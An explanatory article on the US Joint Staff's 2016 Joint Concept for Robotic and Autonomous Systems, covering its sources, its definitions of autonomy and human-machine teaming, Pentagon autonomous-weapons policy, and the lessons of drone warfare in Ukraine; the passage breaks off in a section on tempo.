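# The US Joint Staff's 2016 Joint Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems

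## What the document is and why it was written

The Joint Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems (JCRAS) is a paper that the US Joint Staff issued in October 2016 on how the American armed services should jointly use robots and autonomous software by 2035. It does not give orders or set a budget. The Joint Staff supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, and focuses on the joint force, which is the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and other elements operating together under one commander. Robotic and autonomous systems (RAS) include drone aircraft, driverless vehicles, crewless boats and software with no physical body. The paper's central proposal is that commanders in 2035 should be able to use teams of people and RAS in many combinations.

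Sources give two dates for the Joint Concept, three days apart. *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2018), a Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, dates it to 16 October 2016. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042* (the 2017-2042 Roadmap from here on) gives 19 October, as does a footnote in the Australian Defence Force's *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2020). The later date is probably right, because the department was citing its own document and 16 October 2016 was a Sunday, an odd day to issue a staff paper. The Australian footnote is weaker evidence because its date may come from the Roadmap.

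No published source names the officer who signed the concept, but it was probably the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under the Joint Chiefs' *Guidance for Developing and Implementing Joint Concepts* (CJCSI 3010.02E), an instruction the Chairman issued in August 2016, the Vice Chairman approves and signs every joint concept except the capstone one. However, a chart of the approval process in the same instruction still ends with the Chairman.

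The concept's full text does not appear to be public. The Joint Staff keeps its joint concepts in JEL+, an electronic library that requires a military access card, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's public *Joint Doctrine Home* page had no copy in September 2026. Outsiders know the contents from three documents, some more useful than others.

The earliest source is a set of briefing slides from March 2016, *Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and the Joint Force* (Lutz, 2016). One slide contains the concept's operational question, central idea and three precepts (guiding statements). Colonel Hank Lutz of the Marine Corps led the team responsible for the concept, so the slide is good evidence of what the team intended. Senior officers had seven more months to change the wording, so the slide is not a reliable guide to the final text.

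Appendix B of the 2017-2042 Roadmap summarizes the concept in two pages. Department officials wrote the summary after the concept was signed, so it is the best guide to the overall argument, but it is a careless paraphrase. The Roadmap gives the concept's title in three different versions. The summary also words the central idea differently from Lutz, and without the original, readers cannot tell whether the concept itself changed or the summary only reworded it.

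The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the safest source for the exact wording of the JCRAS. Its analysts copied three definitions from page 2 so closely that one still includes the phrase "for the purposes of this concept", which fits the JCRAS but not a report to Congress. However, these definitions come from only one page of the document.

### What a joint concept can compel

Under CJCSI 3010.02E, a joint concept must describe a present or future military challenge and propose a way for the joint force to meet it better. This definition allows papers that start from a future technology and propose ways to use it, as the JCRAS does.

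Concepts differ from doctrine, the military's body of approved practice. Doctrine is based on existing forces and equipment and is authoritative for current operations. Concepts lack that authority, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff call them "promising, but unproven, ideas that should be rigorously tested". Concepts need not be limited by existing policy, treaties or law, which is useful in a paper about autonomous machines, some of which might carry weapons. But a proposal that conflicts with current policy can't be adopted unless the policy changes.

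A concept alters the armed forces, if it ever does, through a chain of other people's decisions. While drafting, the office that sponsors it lists the capabilities that the idea would need, each in a set form that begins "the Joint Force requires the ability to". After approval comes a transition phase. The sponsor uses wargames, experiments, exercises and formal studies to turn the list into specific recommendations. (For the JCRAS the Joint Staff planned to begin with an implementation plan in fiscal year 2017, according to *Expand core capabilities in support of military interest*, an official progress update.)

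Suppose that one of those studies found that an Army unit could not take over a Navy drone. If only new equipment could close the gap, the sponsor would write a requirement and send it for validation. Joint requirements go to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the highest authority on them. If different training or organisation would close the gap, the sponsor would submit a change recommendation instead. The owners of each process then take over in the application phase. The J-7 directorate handles doctrine, training and education, J-8 handles equipment, and other directorates handle personnel, facilities and policy. Each has its own priorities and pace, and each service keeps the power to validate requirements for equipment that only it uses.

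The JCRAS could therefore bind almost no one. Approval required its sponsor to produce a transition plan and report on it every year to the committees that oversee joint concepts, but it did not require the Navy to buy any boats. The Joint Chiefs warn that accepting a recommendation does not guarantee the result its sponsor wanted. The Director of the Joint Staff may also archive a concept when newer policy overtakes it, when its recommendations have moved on to the right offices, or when further work on it seems useless. After that, nobody should use it as the basis for a new capability proposal.

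Reese (2016), in *OUSD Unmanned Systems Update*, listed the JCRAS alongside the National Security Strategy as part of the Defense Department's current strategic guidance. Shad Reese coordinated work on unmanned systems in the Pentagon's acquisition office. The briefing took place on 2 March 2016, when the concept was still a draft.

### The team and its contributors

The Robotic and Autonomous Systems Team in J-8, the Joint Staff's directorate for force structure, resources and assessment, was responsible for the concept. By then the services had bought many unmanned machines, mostly separately. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Brian Hall, J-8's analyst for autonomy, put the inventory at well over 20,000 vehicles across all domains. According to the Roadmap, the department requested $4.2 billion for unmanned systems in fiscal year 2017, including $1.66 billion for the Navy,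 $1.52 billion for the Air Force and about $0.5 billion for the Army.

Lutz was a lieutenant colonel and the team's lead for ground systems when he described its work in April 2015. As Lutz (2015), in *Joint Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, laid it out, an officer in charge had six sections: ground, maritime and aerospace systems, joint concept development, science and technology, and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together and exchange data). The team had five lines of effort:

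1. to develop and publish a joint concept for RAS;
2. to find and advance opportunities for humans and RAS to interoperate better;
3. to synchronise RAS work across the Defense Department and encourage collaboration;
4. to identify emerging technologies with industry, scientists and universities, and align them with the department's requirements;
5. to provide a forum for developing department policy on RAS.

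All of these tasks except publishing the concept involved coordinating organizations that J-8 did not command. A staff team has few tools for doing that, one of which is an agreed description of what everyone is working toward.

People from well outside J-8 helped draft the concept. The Department of Defense says the work included representatives of the military services, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or for a function such as transport), the Joint Staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and multinational partners. Industry and academia also gave advice. The department names no company, university or country, so it is impossible to tell whose advice influenced the document or whether any of the advisers sold robots.

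Under the August 2016 instruction, a "red team" of independent experts challenges a draft concept's logic and assumptions. The sponsor then tests the draft, often in a seminar wargame or a table-top exercise, and puts it through two rounds of formal comment before the services' operations deputies and the Joint Chiefs review it. How far the JCRAS went through these steps is not on the public record. The team must have done most of its drafting under the previous edition of the instruction, from November 2013, which already set out a framework for putting concepts into effect. The new edition also gave J-7 the main responsibility for the concept programme and ended J-8's role as its joint leader. J-8 was the directorate behind the JCRAS, which appeared two months later.

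### The Third Offset Strategy

The concept was part of a wider Pentagon effort to develop a new offset strategy, a plan to cancel an opponent's advantage, often in numbers, with better technology and better ways of using it. American planners count two earlier offset strategies, the first based on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and the second on precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s on. By 2014 Pentagon leaders feared that rivals were catching up. In August of that year Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, warned that US forces might arrive in a future theatre of war and face an arsenal that would turn their technological advantage "on its head". The Joint Staff later used the passage in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's forecast of future conflict, *Joint Operating Environment 2035* (2016).

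Work's answer was a Third Offset Strategy. In March 2016 Lutz briefed its key points as follows:

- autonomous "deep learning" machines and systems, which improve by training on data;
- collaboration between humans and machines in making decisions;
- assisted-human operations, in which technology helps a person do a task;
- advanced human-machine teaming, where a person works with an unmanned system;
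- semi-autonomous weapons, hardened so that they still function under electronic attack.

Most items on this list still involve people, and the weapons on it are only semi-autonomous. The JCRAS has the same emphasis. Its precepts concern human-RAS teams, autonomy as an enabler, and new concepts of operations, which describe how a commander would use particular forces to achieve an aim.

Work argued that a technology strategy also needed concepts, because new technologies would not be enough without "new operational concepts, new ways of organizing, and long-term strategies", a point Lutz put on a slide in April 2015. A contributor to NDU Press (2017), the publishing arm of the National Defense University, gave another reason. Competitors were building their military networks from technology that everyone could get, in "a world of fast followers", and nobody should expect autonomy to provide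 forty years of superiority. If that is correct, a lead in robots would be short, and a side would get more from it if it had already worked out how to combine robots with its other forces. That is a fair argument for writing a joint concept early, but a weaker one for any particular concept, since fast followers can read and copy ideas too.

Money was also a factor. On the same slide, Lutz quoted the military historians Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, who argued that Western armed forces would have to "innovate with less money and greater ambiguity about potential opponents" than in the Cold War.

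### The threats of 2035 and the question the concept asked

*Joint Operating Environment 2035*, which J-7 published on 14 July 2016 as a basis for new joint concepts, describes the opponents themselves. It says it does not try to predict events, and it groups a range of possible conflicts under two headings. "Contested norms" covers increasingly powerful states, and some non-state groups, that try to replace the rules of the international order with their own. "Persistent disorder" covers weak states that can no longer govern or keep order at home. The document derives six contexts of conflict from these headings: violent ideological competition, threats to US territory and sovereignty, rivalry between major powers, disruption of the global commons such as sea and air routes, a contest for cyberspace, and the break-up of whole regions.

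In this forecast, both sides use robots. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected competitors to seek technological parity with the United States in several key areas by 2035, and to aim long-range weapons at the few, expensive bases and ships that American power abroad depends on. Militants and criminals would have cheap drones, some of them 3D-printed. Swarms of autonomous robots could protect valuable ships and aircraft, stay out longer on missions and make units more lethal. The planners thought that warfare might shift from small numbers of very capable machines to "many, cheap, and 'good enough' systems". Defense News' *Joint Force 2035* (2016) reported that they found it unclear whether the joint force could deal with contested norms and persistent disorder at the same time with the capabilities, methods and money then projected.

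The 2017-2042 Roadmap presents human-RAS teams and autonomy as potential solutions to the challenges forecast in *Joint Operating Environment 2035*. But Lutz was already briefing the concept's question in March 2016, four months before J-7 published that forecast, so the question cannot have come from the published version. The J-8 team may have seen drafts, and the two directorates plainly shared an outlook.

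In the March 2016 wording, the question was how the joint force would employ RAS "to gain and maintain operational advantage" in a future environment marked by greater lethality and sophistication, a faster pace of operations, eroding military advantages, and congestion. This wording presupposes that robots are worth using. A planner who began from the threats alone might have weighed robots against other remedies, such as hardened bases or larger stocks of missiles, but the Chairman's instruction did not require that comparison for a concept built around a technology. The instruction left most of the testing of the idea, and most of the search for gaps that might justify purchases, to wargames and studies after approval.

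## Robots, autonomy and human–machine teams as the concept defines them

On page 2, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the JCRAS defines a robot as a powered machine that can carry out a set of actions under direct human control, computer control or both. It needs at least a platform, software and a power source. It does not have to make its own decisions, so a machine is still a robot if a person controls its every movement.

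The Joint Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems defines autonomy as "the level of independence that humans grant a system" for a given task. It describes autonomy as a self-governing condition in which the system pursues its task using its own situational awareness, planning and decision-making. It also calls autonomy a spectrum, along which people can set how much the machine decides to suit the mission, the risk and the degree of human-machine teaming.

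The Joint Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems uses "RAS" as an umbrella term for systems with a robotic element, an autonomous element or, "more commonly, both". The term comes from universities and the science and technology community.

### Permission and ability

The Department of Defense built its 2017-2042 Roadmap partly on the JCRAS but took its definition of autonomy from a June 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon on technology. That definition, which differs from the one in the JCRAS, describes autonomy as an entity's ability to independently develop and choose among courses of action based on its understanding of the world, itself and the situation. The Roadmap also distinguishes automated systems, which follow prescriptive rules and cannot deviate from them, from autonomous systems, which have broad rules and some room to depart from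 the baseline.

Under the first sentence of the JCRAS definition, a commander can change a drone's autonomy with an order, while under the Roadmap's definition someone has to change the drone itself. What a drone is permitted to do may not match what it is able to do. A drone that can plan its own route may have orders to fly a fixed one, or a commander who is short of operators may let a drone pick its route even though its software does that badly. The second case is more dangerous, and anyone who checked only the drone's permission would miss it.

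The JCRAS defines autonomy by ability as well as permission, since it includes self-government and situational awareness. Including these abilities helps with awkward cases. An old-fashioned landmine, for example, has no plan and hardly any awareness, so the second part of the definition rules it out. If permission were all that mattered, the mine would be one of the most autonomous weapons ever built, because nobody supervises it for years.

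A safety tester should care mainly about what a machine is able to do, because a fault or a hacker can remove a restriction on it. A commander or military lawyer needs to know what the machine is permitted to do, because someone granted that permission and can be held responsible for the result. The Joint Staff wrote the JCRAS with commanders in mind, which probably explains why permission comes first.

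Definitions based on ability also become outdated. In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* placed that standard close to general artificial intelligence, AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. Such a threshold excludes almost every system when officials write it, but better software can later meet it without any decision by officials.

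### Four machines

The definitions agree on some machines and disagree on others.

| Machine | A robot in the JCRAS? | Independence that humans grant | Autonomous in the Roadmap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely driven bomb-disposal robot | Yes | Almost none | No |
| Software-only decision aid | No, it has no platform | Free to analyse but not to act | Yes, if it develops its own plans and chooses among them |
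| Truck that follows a lead vehicle | Yes | Steering and speed, but not the destination | Only if it can depart from the leader's path |
| Phalanx ship-defence gun | Yes | Choosing targets and firing, in automatic mode | Probably not, since it follows fixed rules |

The concept covers bomb-disposal robots only because a robotic and autonomous system can have a robotic element without an autonomous one. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* classes teleoperated ground robots as remote systems. Such a robot may stabilise itself, but a person still navigates.

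The hardest case is a decision aid, such as a program that drafts five ways to move a brigade and recommends one. This is roughly what the Roadmap means by autonomy, but in JCRAS terms, the program's users have only let it make suggestions. If a busy staff accepts its recommendation every time, the program has far more independence in practice than anyone meant to give it.

The department expected supply convoys to use follower trucks in the mid-term, which it called semi-autonomous. Under the Roadmap's test, a truck that exactly repeats the leader's path is only automated. A truck that can find its way around a new obstacle is better described as autonomous, even if both trucks have the same orders.

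The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since about 1980 as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at them without a person choosing each one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) uses the usual definition of autonomous weapons, as those that can select and engage targets without human input once someone activates them, and notes that this includes mundane systems that are decades old. The Department of Defense nevertheless wrote in the Roadmap that it had no autonomous weapon able to "search for, identify, track, select, and engage targets" independently of an operator's input. The Phalanx seems to contradict this, unless switching the gun to automatic counts as input.

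### How a team divides the work

The published excerpts from the JCRAS don't define a human-RAS team, so this description comes from the Roadmap. There, the Department of Defense describes human-machine teaming as the synchronised use of people with manned and unmanned systems to make forces more lethal, more likely to survive and better informed. People contribute judgment and pattern recognition, and machines contribute AI and autonomy. It is odd to assign pattern recognition to people, since deep learning is designed to find patterns in data.

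The Roadmap is more specific about armed teams. The machine would do most of the work of identifying and tracking targets, ranking threats and assessing damage after an attack, while keeping track of friendly forces. The operator would concentrate on the threat and on whether to engage it.

The department also predicted that robots would "evolve from tools into full teammates" in the mid to far term. It did not define a teammate, and it admitted that it had not fully defined the tasks. Its goals for control software give some idea of what it meant. In the mid term, software would give operators reminders, critique their decisions and direct their attention. In the long term, machines would infer what people intended and plan accordingly.

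Discussions of control usually refer to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. In the Roadmap, an operator "in the loop" commands a particular vehicle's path or payload, an operator "on the loop" supervises, and one "off the loop" has no control over an autonomous system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing on autonomous weapons, uses similar terms to describe who chooses targets. An operator is in the loop if the weapon engages only targets the operator has selected, on the loop if the operator can monitor and halt its attacks, and out of the loop if the weapon selects and engages targets on its own.

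These two uses can lead to opposite classifications of the same weapon. Nobody steers a fire-and-forget missile after launch, so its operator is off the loop in the Roadmap's sense. The Congressional Research Service counts the missile as "in the loop" because a person chose the target. An assurance that a human is in the loop is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which sense is meant.

#### One operator, four aircraft

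The Roadmap called for each operator to control several machines and become more of a mission manager. Suppose one operator supervises four armed aircraft searching for missile launchers, and each aircraft needs one minute of attention in every five. The operator has only one spare minute in every five when jamming cuts the link to one of the aircraft.

The aircraft's next action depends on permissions that people set before take-off. They might have told it to fly home, circle until the link returns or carry on searching. An adjustable definition of autonomy is useful here because planners could let the aircraft continue over open sea but order it home near a city. The aircraft must also be capable of what it is permitted to do, and it may struggle to carry on if the jamming also blocks satellite navigation.

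Permission to fire is a separate matter. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If the operator had selected a launcher before the link failed, the aircraft could attack it and still count as semi-autonomous. If the aircraft then found and attacked a second launcher that no operator had selected, it would be acting as an autonomous weapon.

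Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a specific tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones broke the law of war.

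Meanwhile the operator has to deal with the aircraft that has lost its link. The Roadmap suggests using other aircraft to relay communications. If arranging this takes three minutes, the operator has six minutes of work to do in five, so one of the other aircraft goes without attention for a minute. When the link returns, the operator must also find out what the fourth aircraft has seen and done. The department listed rapid resynchronisation after a break in communications as a mid-term goal.

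### Whether teams do better

The Roadmap's authors expected teams to combine the strengths of people and machines and produce "synergy". They did not set out a full argument, but the claim that a team will beat either people or machines alone seems to need these premises:

1. People and machines are good at different things, or at least make different mistakes.
2. Each task goes to whichever of them does it better, even when conditions change.
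3. Working together saves more time and attention than it costs.
4. People trust the machine about as much as it deserves.
5. The team behaves in combat as it did in testing.

The broadest evidence is against the claim as a general rule. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a preregistered meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. It compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was small, but the interval excludes zero. Malone told MIT Sloan that the worse average performance was the team's most surprising finding.

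Human–AI combinations showed performance losses on tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. Combining the two brought gains when humans alone outperformed the AI, but losses when the AI alone outperformed humans. One plausible explanation is that the second premise is false, because people who are worse than a machine at a task may also be bad at knowing when to overrule it. If so, these losses will become more common as AI improves, which is a problem for a concept about 2035.

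Vaccaro and colleagues warn of possible publication bias and of differences between the studies' designs. Their result bears more on decision aids, which offer a second opinion, than on the operator with four aircraft, who can search an area that would otherwise need several crews. A commander might reasonably accept slightly worse decisions in exchange for much wider coverage.

Some mixed groups do outperform both people and machines working alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and machines made for over 2,100 realistic clinical cases. Groups of humans and AI systems were significantly more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because humans and AI made systematically different errors that cancelled out. Accuracy improved when an AI model joined a human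 group or a human joined a group of AI models. This is good evidence for the first premise, at least in medicine. An intelligence staff with an afternoon to study satellite images might be able to pool judgments in a similar way, but a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile would not have time.

#### Workload and trust

In the Roadmap, the Department of Defense expects greater autonomy to reduce the operator's mental load. It also warns that remote operators lose direct sensory information and must rely on displays while doing several things at once, and it asks for tests to ensure that teaming doesn't slow decisions or add to the workload. Both the expectation and the warning could be right. The operator with four aircraft had time to spare until a link failed, which was also when human judgment became most useful. Tests that measure only average workload would miss this change.

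The Roadmap mostly discusses the problem of too little trust in machines. It calls the lack of trust among troops and the public "a major roadblock" and predicts that forces won't use machines they don't trust. It gives less attention to excessive trust, although its section on control interfaces mentions matching trust to a system's reliability. An operator who has watched a machine get 500 identifications right has a good reason to stop checking, and may well miss the first error. The department's remedy is for machines to explain their decisions and plans as they work. That should help, but an overloaded operator has little time to read explanations.

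#### Testing systems that learn

In its summary of the JCRAS, the Department of Defense puts the ability to learn from surroundings, people and networks first among the advantages of future robotic and autonomous systems. This makes the fifth premise difficult to satisfy. Testers examine a particular version of a machine, and if it keeps learning afterwards, troops will go into combat with a version nobody has tested.

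Teaming makes testing harder. If each of four aircraft can be in any of ten operating states, the group has 10⁴, or 10,000, possible combinations, and the operator adds more. The Roadmap acknowledged that test methods would have to handle both teaming and learning, and called for new ones.

Directive 3000.09 limits how far armed machines can learn in service. The Department of Defense requires further tests when a weapon is changed after its initial operational tests, to check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service cites machine learning as one possible cause of such a change. A weapon that altered its own behaviour every day would therefore need constant retesting. Developers could instead collect data during missions and test each update before releasing it, but the weapon would then adapt more slowly.

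### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment over force

The JCRAS did not set weapons policy. The policy in force when the Joint Staff issued it was the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, which took effect in November 2012. The current public text replaced that version on 25 January 2023.

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. It also quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes it hard to establish that a design breaks the rule.

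The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by how people intend to use them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon meant to operate in both ways needs the senior review for autonomous weapons. But a weapon whose software could select targets can still count as semi-autonomous, and avoid that review, if nobody intends to use it that way.

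Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon can complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or request more input if it can't. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

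One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people. The department does not name the Phalanx, but the gun fits this description. It is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, though it probably isn't autonomous under the Roadmap's definition.

The 2023 revision of the directive kept the two-stage review and added the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, Breaking Defense reported. Under those principles, personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use, so they cannot shift responsibility to a robot "teammate". A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive argued in War on the Rocks that people had misread the original. Some campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many insiders believed the policy banned autonomous weapons,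 which it still does not do.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials had 90 days to write it, until early September. Within weeks of the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any changes that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and no new directive was known to be public by early December. The Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress could learn of a new text before the public does.

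Senators have also tried to put parts of the policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists requirements for human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. Inspectors could check most of these requirements. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the bill did not explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means when the military uses AI to plan attacks.

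## The case for a robotic joint force by 2035

Two versions of the concept's central idea are public, and the goal in both is to give the joint force commander more options. Lutz said in a March 2016 briefing that by 2035 the force would employ "integrated teams of RAS and humans in a wide variety of combinations". In Appendix B of the 2017-2042 Roadmap, the Department of Defense instead described integrating RAS into joint operations across all functions, in a sentence that does not mention teams.

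For example, a supply convoy with no crew or escort would fit the Roadmap's version because it would bring RAS into sustainment, one of the joint functions, but it is hardly a team. In either version, "more options" is a weak goal, since a commander can have more options and still lose, and each new option takes money and training time from the others.

The three precepts are public only in the briefing's wording:

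1. employ RAS-human teams;
2. leverage autonomy as a key enabler;
3. integrate RAS to develop innovative concepts of operations.

The department later called the precepts an "aim point" for developing RAS systematically, but did not list them. It said commanders needed new concepts of operations because they would have to combine new robots with the ships, aircraft and vehicles they already had.

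Nobody set out the argument step by step in the Roadmap's summary, but it seems to run like this:

1. Commercial demand will make robots and autonomous software much better by 2035.
2. Allies and potential adversaries will use the same technology.
3. The present force relies on small numbers of expensive weapons, which it cannot replace quickly and which enemies can hit from further and further away.
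4. The advantage will go to whoever best adapts the technology into effective ways of operating.
5. The joint force should therefore start integrating RAS and experimenting with them now.

The first two premises have held up well. In 2016 the department's examples of commercial progress were driverless cars, cancer diagnosis and stock trading. Ten years later, Ukrainian start-ups build drones from American and Taiwanese chips, European optics, and Chinese motors and batteries, according to the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), a journal issue from West Point. Russia also depends on foreign commercial parts.

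The fourth premise is the hardest to test. If a force with plenty of robots loses a war, someone who accepts the premise can always say the force adapted the robots badly.

### Themes instead of predictions

The department said the concept offered broad themes, rather than predictions of specific military uses, because it expected RAS technology to change so much over two decades. This was probably wise, since a list of predictions from 2016 would likely have missed the small, cheap drones that now matter most. Even in 2020, when Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones to great effect, Western governments treated it as a local success, according to Treston Wheat and David Kirichenko in the Modern War Institute journal.

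Almost nothing could prove the concept wrong. Its public excerpts set no target for the number of machines, the share of missions or the level of performance. One useful robot would be enough to make "RAS will expand the commander's options" true, whereas a claim such as "by 2035 a brigade will resupply itself in combat without human drivers" could turn out to be false. The department called for experiments, war games, modelling and simulation, but someone would first have to turn the themes into claims that a war game could refute.

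### The eight advantages

The Roadmap's summary comes closest to such claims in a list of eight advantages, each with a mechanism:

- Learning: machines would go on learning in service, and one vehicle's experience could reach others as a software update.
- Awareness: software would sort and rank data from many sensors, so that troops receive a usable picture and not a pile of raw feeds.
- Endurance: a machine doesn't get tired, so it can travel further and watch a place for longer. Without a crew to accommodate, designers can also try new combinations of sensors and payloads.
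- Efficiency: more capable machines would take over tasks such as supply, mine operations and airlift within a theatre.
- Flexibility: crews would swap hardware modules or download software to give the same machine a different mission.
- Tempo: machines would combine sensor data, move to a good position and act before enemy people or machines could.
- Mass: commanders would field large quantities of inexpensive systems, which factories can replace.
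- Dispersal: spreading a force over many machines would leave an enemy's long-range weapons with fewer targets worth hitting.

The advantages partly conflict. A machine cheap enough to lose by the hundred will not carry the best sensors and processors, so more mass tends to mean less awareness and learning. Awareness and tempo also rely on data links, which an enemy can jam. Mass has by far the most evidence, because Russia and Ukraine have been testing it since 2022.

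### Mass and the war in Ukraine

The argument for mass is mostly that small drones can be replaced quickly. A platoon that loses one can use a spare right away, whereas a navy waits years for a new destroyer.

Ukraine has the boxes. President Volodymyr Zelensky put its output at 10 million drones a year in July 2026 and set a target of 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). The defence ministry's procurement agency had by October ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. (The headline is wrong twice: 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%, and the figure counts deliveries, not production.)

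Drone losses are just as large. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026), Ukrainian units hit 408,000 Russian drones in just under ten months of 2026. Nearly 248,000 were fixed-wing aircraft, nearly 125,000 multirotors and more than 35,000 Iranian-designed Shahed-type long-range attack drones. The ministry represents one side in the war, but it says units record every hit on video and a separate government body, Brave1, checks them.

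That is almost 1,400 drones a day. At that rate, the entire US unmanned inventory of 2017, well over 20,000 vehicles by Hall's count, would have lasted about two weeks. The comparison is rough, since the US total included large aircraft and ground robots, but it shows that "large quantities" in 2016 may have meant far fewer than a long war consumes.

Massed drones have also done great damage. Wheat and Kirichenko cite Ukrainian assessments that drones caused roughly 80% of Russia's battlefield equipment losses by 2025. That share partly reflects Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells, which pushed it to use more drones. Drone hits are also easier to document than artillery hits because drones film them. Wheat and Kirichenko also describe Ukrainian Magura-7 boats, at about $300,000 each, shooting down two Su-30 fighters worth around $50 million each. One jet cost as much as about 167 boats,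 not counting the boats' missiles.

#### Jamming

Most small drones need a radio link to a pilot, and jammers can cut it. The concept would address this with autonomy, but in Ukraine a simpler remedy spread first, which was to guide drones through a fibre-optic cable that electronic warfare could hardly affect. Russia became the first state to use large numbers of these drones during the fighting around Kursk. Russia used them to ambush supply trucks on the approach roads, and Ukraine responded by sending more ground robots to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded.

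This supports the case for mass better than it supports the second precept. Fibre-optic drones still need a pilot. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described current drones as largely remote controlled in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Autonomy is growing, and AI now helps drones on both sides identify and track targets. But so far Ukraine and Russia have generated mass chiefly by training large numbers of pilots. An American force that wanted as many drones with fewer people would depend much more on autonomy, and on operators who can manage several machines when links fail.

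#### Why mass has not decided the war

Wheat and Kirichenko conclude that drones have not fundamentally changed the balance between Russia and Ukraine. They explain this with political scientist Michael Horowitz's theory that cheap technology with commercial origins spreads too quickly for anyone to keep an advantage in it for long. A new drone design stayed effective for about seven months early in the war, three or four months in 2024 and as little as four to six weeks by early 2025.

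The contest over jet-powered drones followed the same pattern in late 2026. Ukraine was shooting down 55% of them in September, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026), and 80% by early December, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). The share getting through therefore fell from 45% to 20%, though Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, called even that "a bloody awful situation". Russia would have to launch 2.25 times as many drones to land the same number of hits, and it may try. Zelensky said that Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

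If numbers matter and designs spread within weeks, the side with the most factories may win. Matthew Revels and Eric Uribe, in the same West Point journal, argue that China now surpasses the United States in manufacturing and in processing the raw materials that drones need. American drones would also have to cross an ocean, while Ukraine's workshops are close to the front. Revels and Uribe want allies to build drones near the likely battlefields, although they admit that America's Indo-Pacific allies lack the industry to match China's. The concept's third premise was right about a weakness in the American force, but an enemy might be better able to use the remedy.

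### Tempo and escalation

The Department of Defense expected machines that "think" at ever-increasing speeds to let commanders decide and act faster than adversaries. This speed is clearly useful in a one-on-one fight, but problems begin when both sides rely on such machines.

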